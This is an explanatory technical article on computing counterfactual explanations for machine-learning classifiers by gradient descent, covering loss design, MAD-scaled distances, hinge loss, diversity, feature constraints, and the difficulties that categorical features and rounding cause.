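# Finding Counterfactual Explanations by Gradient Descent, and Handling Discrete Features

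## What a counterfactual explanation is and what access to the model it takes

A counterfactual explanation states how the facts of a case would have to differ for a machine-learning model to reach another decision. For example, a bank might reject a woman's loan application because a model scored it too low. The bank could tell her that she earns £30,000 a year and would have received the loan if she had earned £45,000. These figures come from *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017), which much later work builds on.

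When the model is a neural network, gradient descent, the procedure that trained the network, can also find the £45,000 income. It works by small steps, which suit an income much better than the answer to a question like "do you rent or own your home?" Most of the practical difficulty comes from discrete features like this one.

### The terms, from one application

Suppose the bank's model uses four features: income (£30,000), number of existing loans (two), whether the applicant has a landline telephone (yes), and housing (rented). This row of values is the *factual input*, the case whose decision needs explaining. A *counterfactual* is a changed version of the factual input that the model assigns to the desired class, here "approve". One counterfactual is the same row with an income of £45,000.

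A decision usually has more than one counterfactual explanation. In the toy model below, the applicant would also get the loan if she paid off one of her two loans and earned £33,750, or if she paid off both and kept her current income. Three properties help in choosing among these explanations.

*Validity* is whether the counterfactual receives the desired class. The test has to use the final row in legal form, with only values that a real application could contain, because a search can pass through rows that no applicant could submit. A method's validity is the share of cases in which it succeeds. DiCE, the method in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Sharma and Tan, 2020), returns several counterfactuals at once. The paper counts only distinct ones, so a method gains nothing by repeating an answer.

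*Proximity* is how close the counterfactual is to the factual input under a stated distance measure, which is needed because £15,000 and one loan have no common unit. Wachter and colleagues divide each feature's change by its median absolute deviation (MAD), a measure of how widely that feature varies in the data. In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) object that the spread of the training data cannot by itself put features on a common scale. They have a point, because the variation in income across a bank's customers is poor evidence of how hard it is for one of them to get a raise.

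Closeness also affects what the reader takes to be the cause. *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (2020) describes two approved alternatives that differ only in the applicant's gender. If the closest one keeps the applicant's gender the same, then gender made no difference, but an applicant who receives the other one will conclude that it did.

*Sparsity* is how few features the counterfactual changes, but researchers score it in opposite directions. If one feature in four changes, Mothilal and colleagues' formula gives 0.75, the share left unchanged. *CEL* (Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of fourteen counterfactual methods, uses the share changed, which is 0.25. A high score therefore means few changes under the first formula and many under the second. Proximity scores also differ in direction, because some authors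 report a distance and others report its negative.

All of these terms describe the model, not the world. Wachter and colleagues state that a counterfactual requires no knowledge of causes. If a lender trusted Capricorns more than other people, "had you been a Capricorn" would be a correct explanation of its decisions. Because a counterfactual ignores causes, it can mislead someone who acts on it. Barocas and colleagues point out that a person who raises her income by changing jobs also resets her length of employment, and if the model uses that feature too, the higher income may not be enough. A counterfactual also applies only to the current model, so if the bank retrains next month, £45,000 may no longer be the right figure.

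### Where the idea comes from

The term "counterfactual" has roots in philosophy, where David Lewis and others analysed "if it had been otherwise" statements by asking what holds in the closest possible world where the condition is true. In machine learning, *Explaining Documents' Classifications* (Martens and Provost, 2011) had already addressed why a classifier puts a given text in a given class. The journal version, *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications*, defines an explanation as a set of words such that deleting all of them changes the document's class, but deleting only some of them does not. In one example, a web page classified as adult content lost that label when six words were deleted, including "erotic", "adult" and, less obviously, "welcome". Adult sites often greet visitors with a page that welcomes them and asks them to confirm their age, which explains the last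 word.

Word removal is a discrete method, since a word is either in the document or not. It can explain why a page received a label but is of little use in explaining why another page did not. Wachter and colleagues noted that it does not extend easily to continuous variables, or even to adding words. Their own proposal covers any feature whose value can increase or decrease.

They named three purposes for it: to help a person understand a decision, to give grounds for contesting it, and to show what would have to change for a better result next time. The article discussed counterfactual explanations in the context of European data protection law, and the EU's highest court has since moved some way towards them. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on a case about an Austrian credit score, it could be appropriate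 to tell people to what extent a change in their data would have led to a different result.

The same optimisation problem also produces adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to fool a classifier. Wachter and colleagues remark that an adversarial example is essentially a counterfactual under another name. *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* separates the two on the grounds that only an adversarial example has to be misclassified. In its thought experiment, an image classifier that is never wrong has no adversarial examples, but it still has counterfactuals, since some picture of a 9 lies closest to a given picture of a 3.

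### Changing the input while the weights stay fixed

A neural network is a long formula that combines *inputs*, which come from the case at hand, with *weights*, which are set during training. The training program computes a loss, a number that is large when the network's outputs are far from the right answers. It then calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss and shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers it. The program repeats these steps without changing the data.

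Unlike training, counterfactual search keeps the weights fixed and changes the inputs. This requires the *input gradient*, which is the derivative of the loss with respect to each input feature.

A small case shows how little separates the two procedures. Suppose that, with the applicant's housing and telephone unchanged, the bank's model comes down to

score = σ(0.8 × income − 0.9 × loans − 1.8)

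where income is in tens of thousands of pounds and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The bank lends when the score reaches 0.5. For an income of 3 and two loans the bracket equals −1.2 and the score is 0.23, a refusal. Let the loss be the squared gap between the score and 1.

By the chain rule, every derivative of this loss contains the factor 2 × (score − 1) × score × (1 − score), which is about −0.27 here. Multiplying this factor by the inputs, 3 and 2, gives the derivatives used in training, −0.82 for the income weight and −0.55 for the loans weight. Multiplying it by the weights, 0.8 and −0.9, gives the input gradient, −0.22 for income and +0.25 for loans. Descent moves against the gradient, so a training step would raise both weights, while a search step raises the income and lowers the number of loans.

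In a deep network the chain of multiplications is longer, but the program already carries it back to the first layer when it trains, and the inputs are one step further. The search is also much the smaller job. One network in the 2017 article, which predicted law students' grades, had 941 weights and three input features, so training adjusted 941 numbers and the search for a counterfactual adjusted three. (The loss that Wachter and colleagues minimise has a second term, for distance from the factual input, which keeps the search near the applicant it started from.)

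The search keeps the model's weights frozen, because changing them would produce a different model, and the result would not explain the one the bank uses.

### Kinds of feature

Using derivatives assumes that a small change in a feature gives another meaningful value. This holds for a *continuous* feature such as income, where £30,100 is as possible as £30,000. The number of existing loans is an *ordered integer*, which has a natural order but no possible values between consecutive integers. The telephone is a *yes/no* feature, which a program stores as 1 or 0. Housing is an *unordered category*, a choice from a list with no natural order.

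If the income in the toy model stays at £30,000 and only the number of loans can fall, the score reaches 0.5 at two-thirds of a loan. But an applicant can't have a fraction of a loan, and at one, the nearest whole number, the bank still refuses.

Discrete features are common in this field. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Statlog (German Credit Data)* (1994), a table of 1,000 people whom a bank classed as good or bad credit risks, has been a standard test case for years. Its 20 features include all four kinds, and Mothilal and colleagues treat 15 of them as categorical. Across the four datasets in their experiments, they count 29 categorical features and 12 continuous ones. In one of those datasets, the only feature they count as continuous is the number of earlier offences, which takes only whole values.

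A column's apparent type can also be wrong. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019) is a corrected version of the same table that fixes severe errors in the older file's coding information. According to its notes, the number of existing credits was sorted into bands, and the original values are lost. A counterfactual that raises this feature by one therefore moves the applicant up a band, which may not mean one more loan. Another column combines sex and marital status and gives single men and non-single women the same code, so a counterfactual that moves someone to that code can't be stated as a specific change in sex or marital status.

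Networks take numbers, so categories need a numerical form. Numbering the housing options 1, 2 and 3 would put "own" halfway between "rent" and "free" and make free housing twice as far from renting as owning is, none of which is true. *One-hot encoding* avoids this by writing a category with K levels as K numbers, one equal to 1 and the rest 0. The German table has three housing levels (rent, own, and living somewhere for free), which become:

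| Housing | rent | own | free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rents | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Owns | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Lives for free | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Every pair of levels is now equally far apart. A move from renting to owning changes two numbers, but it still counts as one changed feature when measuring sparsity. However, the network can compute a score and a gradient for any three numbers in those places, including (0.6, 0.4, 0), which, unlike (1, 0, 0), doesn't describe any applicant's housing. Gradient descent on its own does not avoid these points.

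### Levels of access

*Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning*, a review of the field by Verma, Dickerson and Hines (2020), distinguishes access to a model's complete internals, access to its gradients, and access to its prediction function alone. Prediction access can be divided further, since some systems return a probability and others only a decision.

| What the searcher has | What that makes possible |
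|---|---|
| Weights | Reading the model's structure, passing it to an exact solver, and computing gradients if the model is differentiable |
| Gradients | Running gradient descent on the input |
| Output probabilities | Seeing whether a change brings the score nearer to the threshold |
| Labels only | Seeing which side of the threshold a candidate falls on |

Full access to a model's internals does not always provide a useful gradient. A decision tree, for example, splits its inputs at fixed cut-offs, so its output is flat almost everywhere and jumps only at those cut-offs.

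Someone without access to gradients can sometimes estimate them by querying the model. *On Gradient-like Explanation under a Black-box Setting* (2023) makes the general point that queries can stand in for internal access. In the toy model, the score is 0.231 at £30,000 and 0.246 at £31,000, which implies a slope of 0.145 per £10,000; the exact figure is 0.142. This method takes at least one extra query per feature at every step of the search. It fails if the system returns only labels, because both queries return "refuse" and the estimated slope is zero. It also fails for the number of loans if the system accepts only whole numbers, even if it returns scores.

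A *model-specific method* uses the model's internals, such as its weights or gradients, while a *model-agnostic method* uses only the model's outputs (probabilities or labels) and so works on any model. Of the 29 methods in Verma and colleagues' comparison, ten need only outputs, nine need gradients, eight need the complete internals, and two can run with or without gradients.

The terms "model-agnostic" and "model-specific" are sometimes used loosely in the literature. *On the computation of counterfactual explanations* (2019) calls counterfactual explanations an instance of model-agnostic methods, then reviews model-specific ways of computing them. The two statements are compatible because "model-agnostic" describes the form of the explanation, which fits any model, while "model-specific" describes the search for one.

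The same distinction explains the title of the 2017 article. "Without opening the black box" refers to what the applicant hears, which is a sentence about her income and nothing about the model's internal logic. The search that produces this sentence does use the model's internals. Wachter and colleagues say the search is efficient because state-of-the-art models are differentiable, and Verma and colleagues list the method as one that needs gradients. Mothilal and colleagues likewise describe the model as a black box "to end users" while running gradient descent through it.

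The choice of method depends first on what access the searcher has to the model. A bank's engineers have the weights and can run gradient descent whenever the model is differentiable. An outside auditor who can only submit applications and read the replies needs a model-agnostic method, even if the model is a differentiable neural network.

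## Setting up the loss and running gradient descent

An engineer with access to the model's gradients needs a loss that falls when the decision changes and rises as the candidate moves away from the applicant. Wachter and colleagues put both into one formula:

min over x′, max over λ: λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the factual input, x′ is the candidate that the search adjusts, f(x′) is the model's score for it, and y′ is the target score. The squared term is the *prediction loss*, and d measures the distance between x and x′. The number λ sets the weight of the prediction loss relative to the distance.

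The maximum over λ is a way of writing "the score must equal the target". If a candidate misses the target, raising λ increases its loss without limit. Only candidates that hit the target keep a finite loss, and the minimum then picks the closest of them. A program can't raise a number to infinity, so Wachter and colleagues approximate this with a loop:

1. Fill x′ with random values.
2. Hold λ and the model's weights fixed, and run gradient descent on x′.
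3. If the score is still too far from the target, raise λ and descend again.
4. Repeat from other random values, and keep the candidate with the lowest loss.

Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues (2026) still use the same general form in *Counterfactual Training*, a prediction loss plus a weighted penalty, and note that most methods still minimise it by gradient descent. In the 2017 formula, λ multiplies the prediction loss, so raising it pushes the candidate harder towards approval. In *Counterfactual Training* and DiCE, λ multiplies the penalty instead, so raising it holds the candidate closer to the applicant.

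### Distance in MADs

For d, Wachter and colleagues suggest adding up the absolute changes, each divided by that feature's MAD:

d(x, x′) = Σ |x_k − x′_k| / MAD_k

A feature's MAD is the median distance between its values and their median. Five customers with incomes of £20,000, £25,000, £30,000, £40,000 and £90,000 have a median income of £30,000. The distances from it are £10,000, £5,000, £0, £10,000 and £60,000, so the MAD is £10,000. The standard deviation is about £25,000, mostly because of the one high earner. If she earned £900,000, the standard deviation would rise to about £350,000, but the MAD would not change.

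If more than half the customers share the same value for a feature, as they might for "income from investments", that feature's MAD is zero and the formula divides by zero. The program then has to divide by something else, such as the standard deviation.

The sum of absolute values is called the L1 or Manhattan distance. The main alternative is to sum squares, and the choice affects how many features change.

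### A worked example

Suppose a bank's model uses income and debt, both in thousands of pounds, and computes

logit = 0.1 × income − 0.2 × debt − 1.4

The *logit* is the raw number that the model converts into a score between 0 and 1. The bank lends when the logit is at least 0, which corresponds to a score of at least 0.5. An applicant with an income of 30 and a debt of 12 has a logit of −0.8 and a score of 0.31, so the bank refuses. The MADs are 10 for income and 4 for debt.

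One MAD of extra income raises the logit by 1.0, while one MAD less debt raises it by 0.8. Three of the ways to close the gap of 0.8 are:

| Change | Income | Debt | L1 distance | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income alone | 38.0 | 12.0 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Debt alone | 30.0 | 8.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Both | 34.9 | 10.4 | 0.88 | 0.39 |

L1 adds the same penalty for every MAD a feature moves, however far it has already moved, so the penalty is smallest when the whole change is made in the feature that moves the logit most per MAD. A squared distance adds very little for the first part of a change and more for each further part, so the penalty is smallest when the change is spread over both features. With a hundred features, a squared distance tends to produce a hundred small changes, which is useless as advice. In the 2017 article's law-school example, switching to L1 left every student's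 earlier grade average unchanged.

The squared case even has a formula. Pawelczyk, Tiyavorabun and Kasneci (2022), in *Decomposing Counterfactual Explanations for Consequential Decision Making*, derive an approximate best step for a more elaborate method, and if the features move directly it reduces to

change = (target logit − current logit) / (λ + ‖w‖²) × w

where w is the gradient of the logit, ‖w‖² is the sum of its squared entries, and λ weights the distance. In MADs, w is (1.0, −0.8). With λ close to zero the formula gives +0.49 MAD of income and −0.39 MAD of debt, which is the last row of the table.

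We start gradient descent from the factual input, with λ = 10, a target score of 1 and both features measured in MADs. The *learning rate*, the number we multiply the gradient by to get each step, is 0.1.

The derivative of the prediction loss with respect to the logit is 2 × 10 × (0.31 − 1) × 0.31 × 0.69, or −2.95. Multiplying this by the effect of one MAD on the logit gives −2.95 for income and +2.36 for debt. The distance term contributes nothing at this first step, because an absolute value has no derivative at zero and the usual software returns 0 there. The step raises income by 0.295 MAD, to £32,950, and cuts debt by 0.236 MAD, to about £11,060. The logit rises from −0.80 to −0.32.

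From the second step on, the distance term pulls each feature back towards its original value with a gradient of 1 per MAD, but the prediction loss still outweighs it. After the third step, income is £36,300, debt is £10,100 and the score is 0.55, so the bank would now approve.

However, stopping here changes both income and debt when changing income alone would be enough, and the L1 distance is 1.10 instead of 0.80. If the descent continues until it settles, debt returns to about £12,000, as it should, but income climbs to £48,500. Neither stopping point gives the right income of £38,000 because of the value of λ.

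### Setting λ and choosing the prediction loss

The next table shows where the search settles for different values of λ. Debt ends at £12,000 in every case.

| λ | Income (score), target 1 | Income (score), target 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | £30,000 (0.31) | £30,000 (0.31) |
| 4 | £38,000 (0.50) | £30,000 (0.31) |
| 10 | £48,500 (0.74) | £30,000 (0.31) |
| 20 | £53,600 (0.83) | £33,800 (0.40) |
| 100 | £63,300 (0.93) | £37,200 (0.48) |
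| 1,000 | £75,700 (0.98) | £37,900 (0.498) |

When λ is too small, the distance term cancels the push towards approval and the output is the original applicant. When λ is too large and the target is 1, the search runs far past the threshold, because the squared loss keeps pushing the score towards 1 after the bank has approved the applicant. A target of exactly 0.5 prevents the overshoot, but the score then approaches the threshold from below and never reaches it, so the "counterfactual" is still a refusal. A target slightly over the threshold, such as 0.55, avoids this.

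With a target of 1, the remedy is to start λ low, raise it gradually and stop at the first approval. The increases should be small, since doubling λ from 3 to 6 lands on £43,700. After the first approval, it is therefore worth trying values between the last two. This tuning can take up much of the running time. In the experiments on images of handwritten digits in *Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations Guided by Prototypes* (2019), finding a good range for this weight took up most of the search time with the simplest loss.

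For a harder problem, Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict the risk of diabetes in women of Pima heritage from eight measurements, including age, body mass index and number of pregnancies. They then asked what would have to differ for a woman's risk score to be 0.5, using the L1 distance in MADs and keeping every variable inside the range of the training data. In one result, a two-hour insulin reading of 154.3 would have brought a woman's score to 0.51. Another result changed both glucose and insulin. If these women started above 0.5, a finite λ would leave them just short of the target, at a score such as 0.51. The article shows three such results and reports no success rate, so the example is best read as a historical proof of concept.

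Mothilal and colleagues tackle the overshoot by changing the prediction loss. When approval is the goal, DiCE uses a *hinge loss*:

max(0, 1 − logit)

This loss falls linearly until the logit reaches 1, a score of 0.73, and is zero from there on. Past that point, only the distance term acts, pulling the candidate back towards the original input. In the toy model, the search settles at £48,000 for any distance weight below 1 and stays at the starting point for higher weights. Mothilal and colleagues observe that incomes in their loan data went to extreme values under other losses but never under the hinge loss.

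But £48,000 is still £10,000 more than the applicant needs. The 1 in the formula is a safety margin, and replacing it with 0.1 lowers the answer to £39,000. Some margin is useful, though, because a candidate exactly on the threshold can fail after even a small adjustment.

The hinge loss also works better when the model is confident in refusing an applicant. For an applicant with a logit of −8, the score is 0.0003, and the slope of the squared loss is about 440 times smaller than it was at −0.8. With the squared loss, the search doesn't move until λ reaches about 1,500, and that λ then carries it far beyond the threshold. The slope of the hinge loss is the same at −8 as at −0.8. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers, does not flatten there either, and *Explaining Black-Box Models through Counterfactuals* (2023) lists both as conventional choices. *Counterfactual Explanations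 for Hypergraph Neural Networks* (2026) reports the same flatness when a model is overconfident, and deals with it by computing the learning rate from the current loss and the number of steps left.

The choice of loss affects whether λ can be the same for everyone. Mothilal and colleagues fix their weights in advance because they find it problematic to give people explanations made under different settings. Fixing λ is workable with a hinge loss on the logit. But with a squared loss on the score, the two applicants above need values of λ that differ by a factor of several hundred, so a single value won't work for one of them.

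### Learning rate, stopping and starting points

Wachter and colleagues say that the choice of optimiser hardly matters and that any that can train the classifier will work. They use Adam, a common variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each feature. DiCE also uses Adam, with a learning rate of 0.05 and at most 5,000 steps.

The learning rate needs to be chosen carefully. In the toy model with λ at 10, a rate of 1 instead of 0.1 makes the first step land on an income of £59,500 and a debt of £2,600. The bank approves, so a program that stops at the first approval returns this row after a single step. The row counts as valid, but it is terrible advice. If the rate is far too small, the search uses all its steps and ends in a refusal while the loss is still falling.

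*Evaluating Counterfactual Explanation Methods on Incomplete Inputs* (2026), which ran the 2017 method on cases with missing values, found that higher learning rates tended to improve validity. The suggested reason is that a bigger last step lands further beyond the threshold. If that is right, some of the improvement comes with a loss of proximity, so anyone tuning the rate should track both.

The stopping rule matters for the same reason. Pawelczyk and colleagues stop as soon as the class flips, while Altmeyer and colleagues wait until the probability of the desired class reaches a preset level. DiCE continues until the result is valid and the loss has stopped falling. Under the first rule, the search would return £36,300 and £10,100 for the toy applicant, with both features changed.

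With an L1 distance term, the loss may never settle under plain gradient descent. At a learning rate of 0.1, debt keeps jumping around £12,000 by up to several hundred pounds, because the gradient of the distance term changes sign there without getting any smaller. *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation* (2019) reports the same poor convergence in a related explanation problem and uses *proximal* gradient descent instead. This method takes a step on the smooth part of the loss alone, then shrinks every feature's total change by a fixed amount and sets any change smaller than that amount to zero. In the toy model the amount is 0.1 MAD, and debt stays at exactly £12,000.

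With a neural network, the loss can also have *local minima*, points where every small step increases the loss even though a better solution exists further away. In the 2026 tests on incomplete inputs, low validity on one dataset was attributed to local minima, and tuning helped but did not solve the problem. A local minimum can also leave an applicant with a valid answer that is much more demanding than necessary, which is harder to notice than an invalid one.

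Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, show how large that effect can get. They deliberately trained networks so that a small shift in the starting point would lead to a different minimum. On data about crime in US communities, the 2017 method found counterfactuals at an average distance of 35.3 for one group. When they added the shift before searching, the average fell to 1.8. An ordinary network should be less sensitive to the starting point, but its owner can't confirm that from a single run.

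Slack and colleagues then varied the starting point. When the search began from the average of the approved cases, the trick still cut the distance by a factor of 16.9. That factor fell to 4.3 with random starts and to 1.2 when the search started from the factual input plus random noise, although the manipulated network was also less accurate in that last test. It is therefore sensible to run the search from the factual input, several noisy copies of it and a few random points, and to keep the closest valid result. If the distances differ widely between runs, local minima are a problem for that model.

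### Asking for several counterfactuals

Wachter and colleagues suggest that the different minima found by restarts could give the applicant a set of alternatives, but nothing guarantees that restarts will find different minima. In the toy model, every restart leads to the same £38,000. When Mothilal and colleagues used the approach to look for ten counterfactuals per person in COMPAS, a dataset about bail decisions, most of the results were duplicates or invalid.

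DiCE instead searches for all k counterfactuals together and adds a term that grows as they spread out. It builds a k-by-k table K of similarities,

K_ij = 1 / (1 + dist(c_i, c_j))

so that two identical counterfactuals have a similarity of 1 and distant ones a similarity near 0. The diversity score is the determinant of K. For two counterfactuals it equals 1 − K₁₂². If they are identical the score is 0, and if they are 0.1 MAD apart it is 0.17. The two single-feature answers in the toy model (income of £38,000 or debt of £8,000) are 1.8 MADs apart and score 0.87. The score can never exceed 1, so there is little to gain from pushing counterfactuals apart once they are clearly different.

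The full DiCE loss is the average hinge loss, plus 0.5 times the average distance from the applicant, minus 1 times the determinant. Mothilal and colleagues chose these weights by trying a grid of values. They also add small random numbers to the diagonal of K to avoid numerical trouble when counterfactuals nearly coincide.

With this loss, nearly all of the requested counterfactuals were valid and distinct on all four datasets. Proximity got worse, however, because some of the alternatives have to lie further from the applicant than the best one. An applicant who only wants the smallest change is better off without the diversity term.

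### Ranges, frozen features and one-way features

Gradient descent can handle several real-world restrictions on features with almost no extra work. To keep a feature within a range, the program *clips* it after every step, replacing any value outside the range with the nearest allowed one. DiCE lets the user set these ranges, such as an income of no more than $200,000. To freeze a feature, the program sets that feature's gradient to zero before the optimiser uses it, or restores the feature's original value after each step.

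Some features can change in only one direction. For example, a person can't act on advice to become younger or have fewer children. The CADEX method, from *Explaining Deep Learning Models with Constrained Adversarial Examples* (Moore, Hammerla and Watkins, 2019), handles this by multiplying the gradient by a *mask*, a list of ones and zeros. The mask keeps a feature's gradient only if it points in the permitted direction. Implementing the formula as printed would also freeze unrestricted features, because it gives them a zero, although according to the text they may move either way.

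If the program updates such a mask at every step, the mask can prevent the search from correcting an overshoot. Suppose the search raises age from 30 to 35 when 32 would have been enough. The distance term then pulls age back toward 30, but the mask blocks the decrease, so age stays at 35. Clipping avoids this problem. If the allowed range for age starts at the applicant's current age, the search can raise age and lower it again but never end below 30.

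CADEX also uses a mask to limit how many features change. It computes the gradient once at the start, picks the few features with the largest entries, and zeroes the gradient for all other features throughout the search. Unlike an L1 penalty, this guarantees a maximum number of changes. Skipping the top feature produces an alternative counterfactual, because the search has to change other features instead. In the toy model, keeping only the top feature gives the counterfactual with higher income, and skipping it gives the one with lower debt.

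The ranking depends on the units. Income has the larger gradient per MAD, but debt has the larger gradient per thousand pounds (0.2 against 0.1). A mask built from raw units would therefore pick debt, which has to move more MADs for the same effect. The program should put the features on a common scale before ranking them. The first gradient may also be a poor guide further away, and Moore and colleagues acknowledge that a masked search can get stuck or never cross the boundary.

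### Keeping the number of changes small

Adding the number of changed features to the loss doesn't help gradient descent, because the count is flat almost everywhere. When debt moves from £12,000 to £11,999, the count jumps from 0 to 1, and it stays at 1 however much further debt falls. The derivative is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it doesn't exist, so it gives no direction for descent to follow. Mothilal and colleagues leave the count out for a different reason, that it is non-convex (roughly, not bowl-shaped), and *Actionable and diverse counterfactual explanations incorporating domain knowledge and plausibility constraints* (2025) gives the same reason for saying that a gradient-based loss can't include it. But non-convexity alone doesn't rule the count out, since the score of a neural network is also non-convex and gradient descent still works on it.

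After the search has finished, DiCE makes the counterfactuals sparser by restoring slightly changed continuous features to their original values, one at a time, for as long as the model keeps giving the desired class. A change counts as slight if it is smaller than both the feature's MAD and a low percentile of the feature's typical deviations. On all four datasets, this made the counterfactuals sparser and closer to the original, but somewhat less diverse.

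Restoring a feature to its original value only works if the candidate's logit is far enough above the approval threshold. A candidate with an income of £46,000 and a debt of £11,000 has a logit of exactly 1. Putting its debt back to £12,000 lowers the logit to 0.8, and the bank still approves. But the candidate that stopped at the first approval, with an income of £36,300 and a debt of £10,100, has a logit of only 0.2, so restoring either its debt or its income leads to a refusal. The margin in the hinge loss helps by pushing the candidate beyond the first approval, so that a feature can be restored without losing it.

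The greedy procedure also stops too early because it does not adjust the other features. In the successful case, the applicant still has an income target of £46,000, when £38,000 would be enough. Freezing the restored features and running the descent again on the rest with a smaller margin fixes this.

### A recent loss with more terms

*GradCFA* (Sanderson, Mao and Woo, 2025) combines most of these ideas in one loss. The loss has terms for the prediction, the distance in MADs, the share of features changed, the diversity of the set, and plausibility, measured by the distance to the nearest real cases in the data. Another term handles one-hot categories. Each of the four optional qualities has its own weight, and if one misses the user's threshold, the program increases the penalty for it.

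After the descent settles, GradCFA checks the total loss. If the loss is too high, it adds random noise to the features that have already changed and runs the descent again, up to a maximum number of attempts. Leaving the unchanged features alone preserves sparsity. On a credit-approval dataset, these restarts cut the average distance from 0.23 to 0.15 and the share of features changed from 0.27 to 0.18. Sanderson and colleagues chose their settings by a grid search on the test data, which probably makes these figures look somewhat better than they should.

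As printed, the sparsity term counts the features that differ from the original by at least a small amount ε, so it has the flatness problem described above and contributes nothing to the gradient. Yet adding it to a loss with only prediction and distance terms lowered the share of changed features from 0.51 to 0.31 on a fetal-health dataset and from 0.19 to 0.16 on the credit data. On an obesity dataset, the share stayed at 0.25. One possible explanation is that parts of the algorithm use the loss value, not its slope, to decide whether to restart with noise and which set of counterfactuals to return. In that case the term selects sparse results without steering the search towards them. Making the descent itself favour few changes still requires L1, a proximal step or a mask.

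*DiPACE*, by Sanderson, Mao and Woo, describes a related method but prints the same term with the inequality reversed, so it counts unchanged features. Code copied from that formula would favour candidates with more changes.

On the credit data, GradCFA averages 0.81 across five measures, against 0.64 for the 2017 method. But one of those measures is the model's average confidence in the desired class (0.78 against 0.56), with higher scored as better. If an applicant wants to know the least she has to change, a good search should produce a confidence just over the threshold. The older method's counterfactuals were one-fifth as far from the applicant (0.03 against 0.15) and changed about half as many features.

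## Why categorical features fail under descent, and what a penalty can fix

The law-school network from the 2017 article shows how descent can fail on a categorical feature. Wachter and colleagues trained it to predict first-year grades from a student's earlier grade average (GPA), entrance exam score (LSAT) and race, which the data codes as 0 for white and 1 for black. For five students, they asked what would have to differ for the predicted score to be 0, which represents an average grade, using a plain squared distance. Each cell below gives a feature's original value, its value after descent on all three features, and its value when race was held at 0 or 1.

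| Student | Score | Race | GPA | LSAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0, 0.3, 0 | 3.1, 3.0, 1.5 | 39.0, 39.0, 38.4 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 0, 0.9, 0 | 3.7, 3.5, −1.6 | 48.0, 47.9, 45.9 |
| 3 | −0.77 | 1, −0.3, 0 | 3.3, 3.5, 5.3 | 28.0, 28.1, 28.9 |
| 4 | −0.83 | 1, −0.4, 0 | 2.4, 2.6, 4.8 | 28.5, 28.6, 29.4 |
| 5 | −0.57 | 0, −1.0, 0 | 2.7, 2.9, 8.4 | 18.3, 18.4, 20.6 |

No person has a race value of 0.3 or −1.0, but the network still computes a grade from such values. It learned a bias from the data, so its predicted grade falls as the race value rises. Student 5 is white and has a low predicted grade, so the closest counterfactual with a higher grade has a race value of −1.0, one full unit past "white".

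Clipping race to the range from 0 to 1 removes the negative values but leaves 0.3 and 0.9, which are already inside the range. (The article places these fractions in the bottom two rows of its table, but they are in the top two.) A better distance doesn't remove the fractions either. With the L1 distance measured in MADs, the five race values were 0.1, 0.0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1.

Rounding only the race in student 4's L1 result from 0.2 to 0 would leave the student with an LSAT target 3.5 points too high. The result combined that 0.2 with an LSAT of 39.3, but an LSAT of 35.8 is enough when race is held at 0.

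Wachter and colleagues therefore ran the search once with race held at 0 and once with race held at 1, and kept the closer result. These runs produced the third value in each cell. The impossible GPAs among those values come from the unweighted distance and disappear with L1. With L1, the counterfactuals for the two black students raise the LSAT score and change race to white, while those for the three white students include no change in race, although the same network uses race for all five.

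With race held fixed, student 2's result is probably not the closest legal answer. Its squared distance is 32.5, mostly because the GPA falls to −1.6. The unrestricted search had already found an average grade at a distance of 0.86 with race at 0.9, so a run with race held at 1 should need only small corrections and finish at a distance a little above 1. That run may have got stuck, in which case the comparison picked the wrong race for this student, and race was the variable of interest in this experiment. Because any of these runs can get stuck, each needs its own restarts.

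### What one run per value costs

With more than one categorical feature, each combination of levels needs its own run, so three housing levels and a yes/no telephone feature need six runs. *Tabular Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (Zhang, Barr and Paisley, 2025) gives the count as the product of the numbers of levels and calls it infeasible when there are many categorical variables. Ten features with four levels each would need 1,048,576 runs. Even if the 15 categorical features in the German credit data had only two levels each, one applicant would need 32,768 runs, not counting restarts.

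Allowing only a few categories to change at once greatly reduces the number of runs. With ten features of four levels, allowing at most one switch leaves 31 runs, and allowing two leaves 436. Few people can act on three categorical changes, so limiting the switches is a sensible first approach for a small network, though it misses any counterfactual that needs more of them.

The alternative is *relaxation*, which lets every entry of a one-hot block take any value from 0 to 1, so that a single descent can move all features together. The program then has to turn each block back into a category, which Mothilal and colleagues do by picking the level with the largest entry. The *rounding gap* is the difference between the model's output at the relaxed solution and its output at the legal input that solution rounds to. A loss with only prediction and distance terms does nothing to keep this gap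 small.

### How rounding undoes an approval

Suppose that for a tenant, with everything else unchanged, the bank's model comes down to

logit = −1 + 2.5 × own

where "own" is the middle entry of her housing block (rent, own, free). The bank refuses her at −1 and would approve her at 1.5 if she owned her home, so a legal counterfactual is one switch away. Descent shifts her block from rent towards own and reaches a logit of 0 at (0.6, 0.4, 0). The largest entry there is still rent. Rounding returns the original applicant, her score drops from 0.50 to 0.27, and the bank refuses.

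A safety margin helps in this case. The hinge loss stays positive until the logit reaches 1, so descent raises "own" to 0.8, which rounds to owning. But if owning added 5 to the logit instead of 2.5, the search would reach the same margin at 0.4, and rounding would return her to renting. Starting from −1 with a margin of 1, the switch survives rounding only if its effect on the logit is below 4. So the larger a category's effect on the logit, the smaller the fractional change required to reach the margin, and the more likely rounding is to discard that change.

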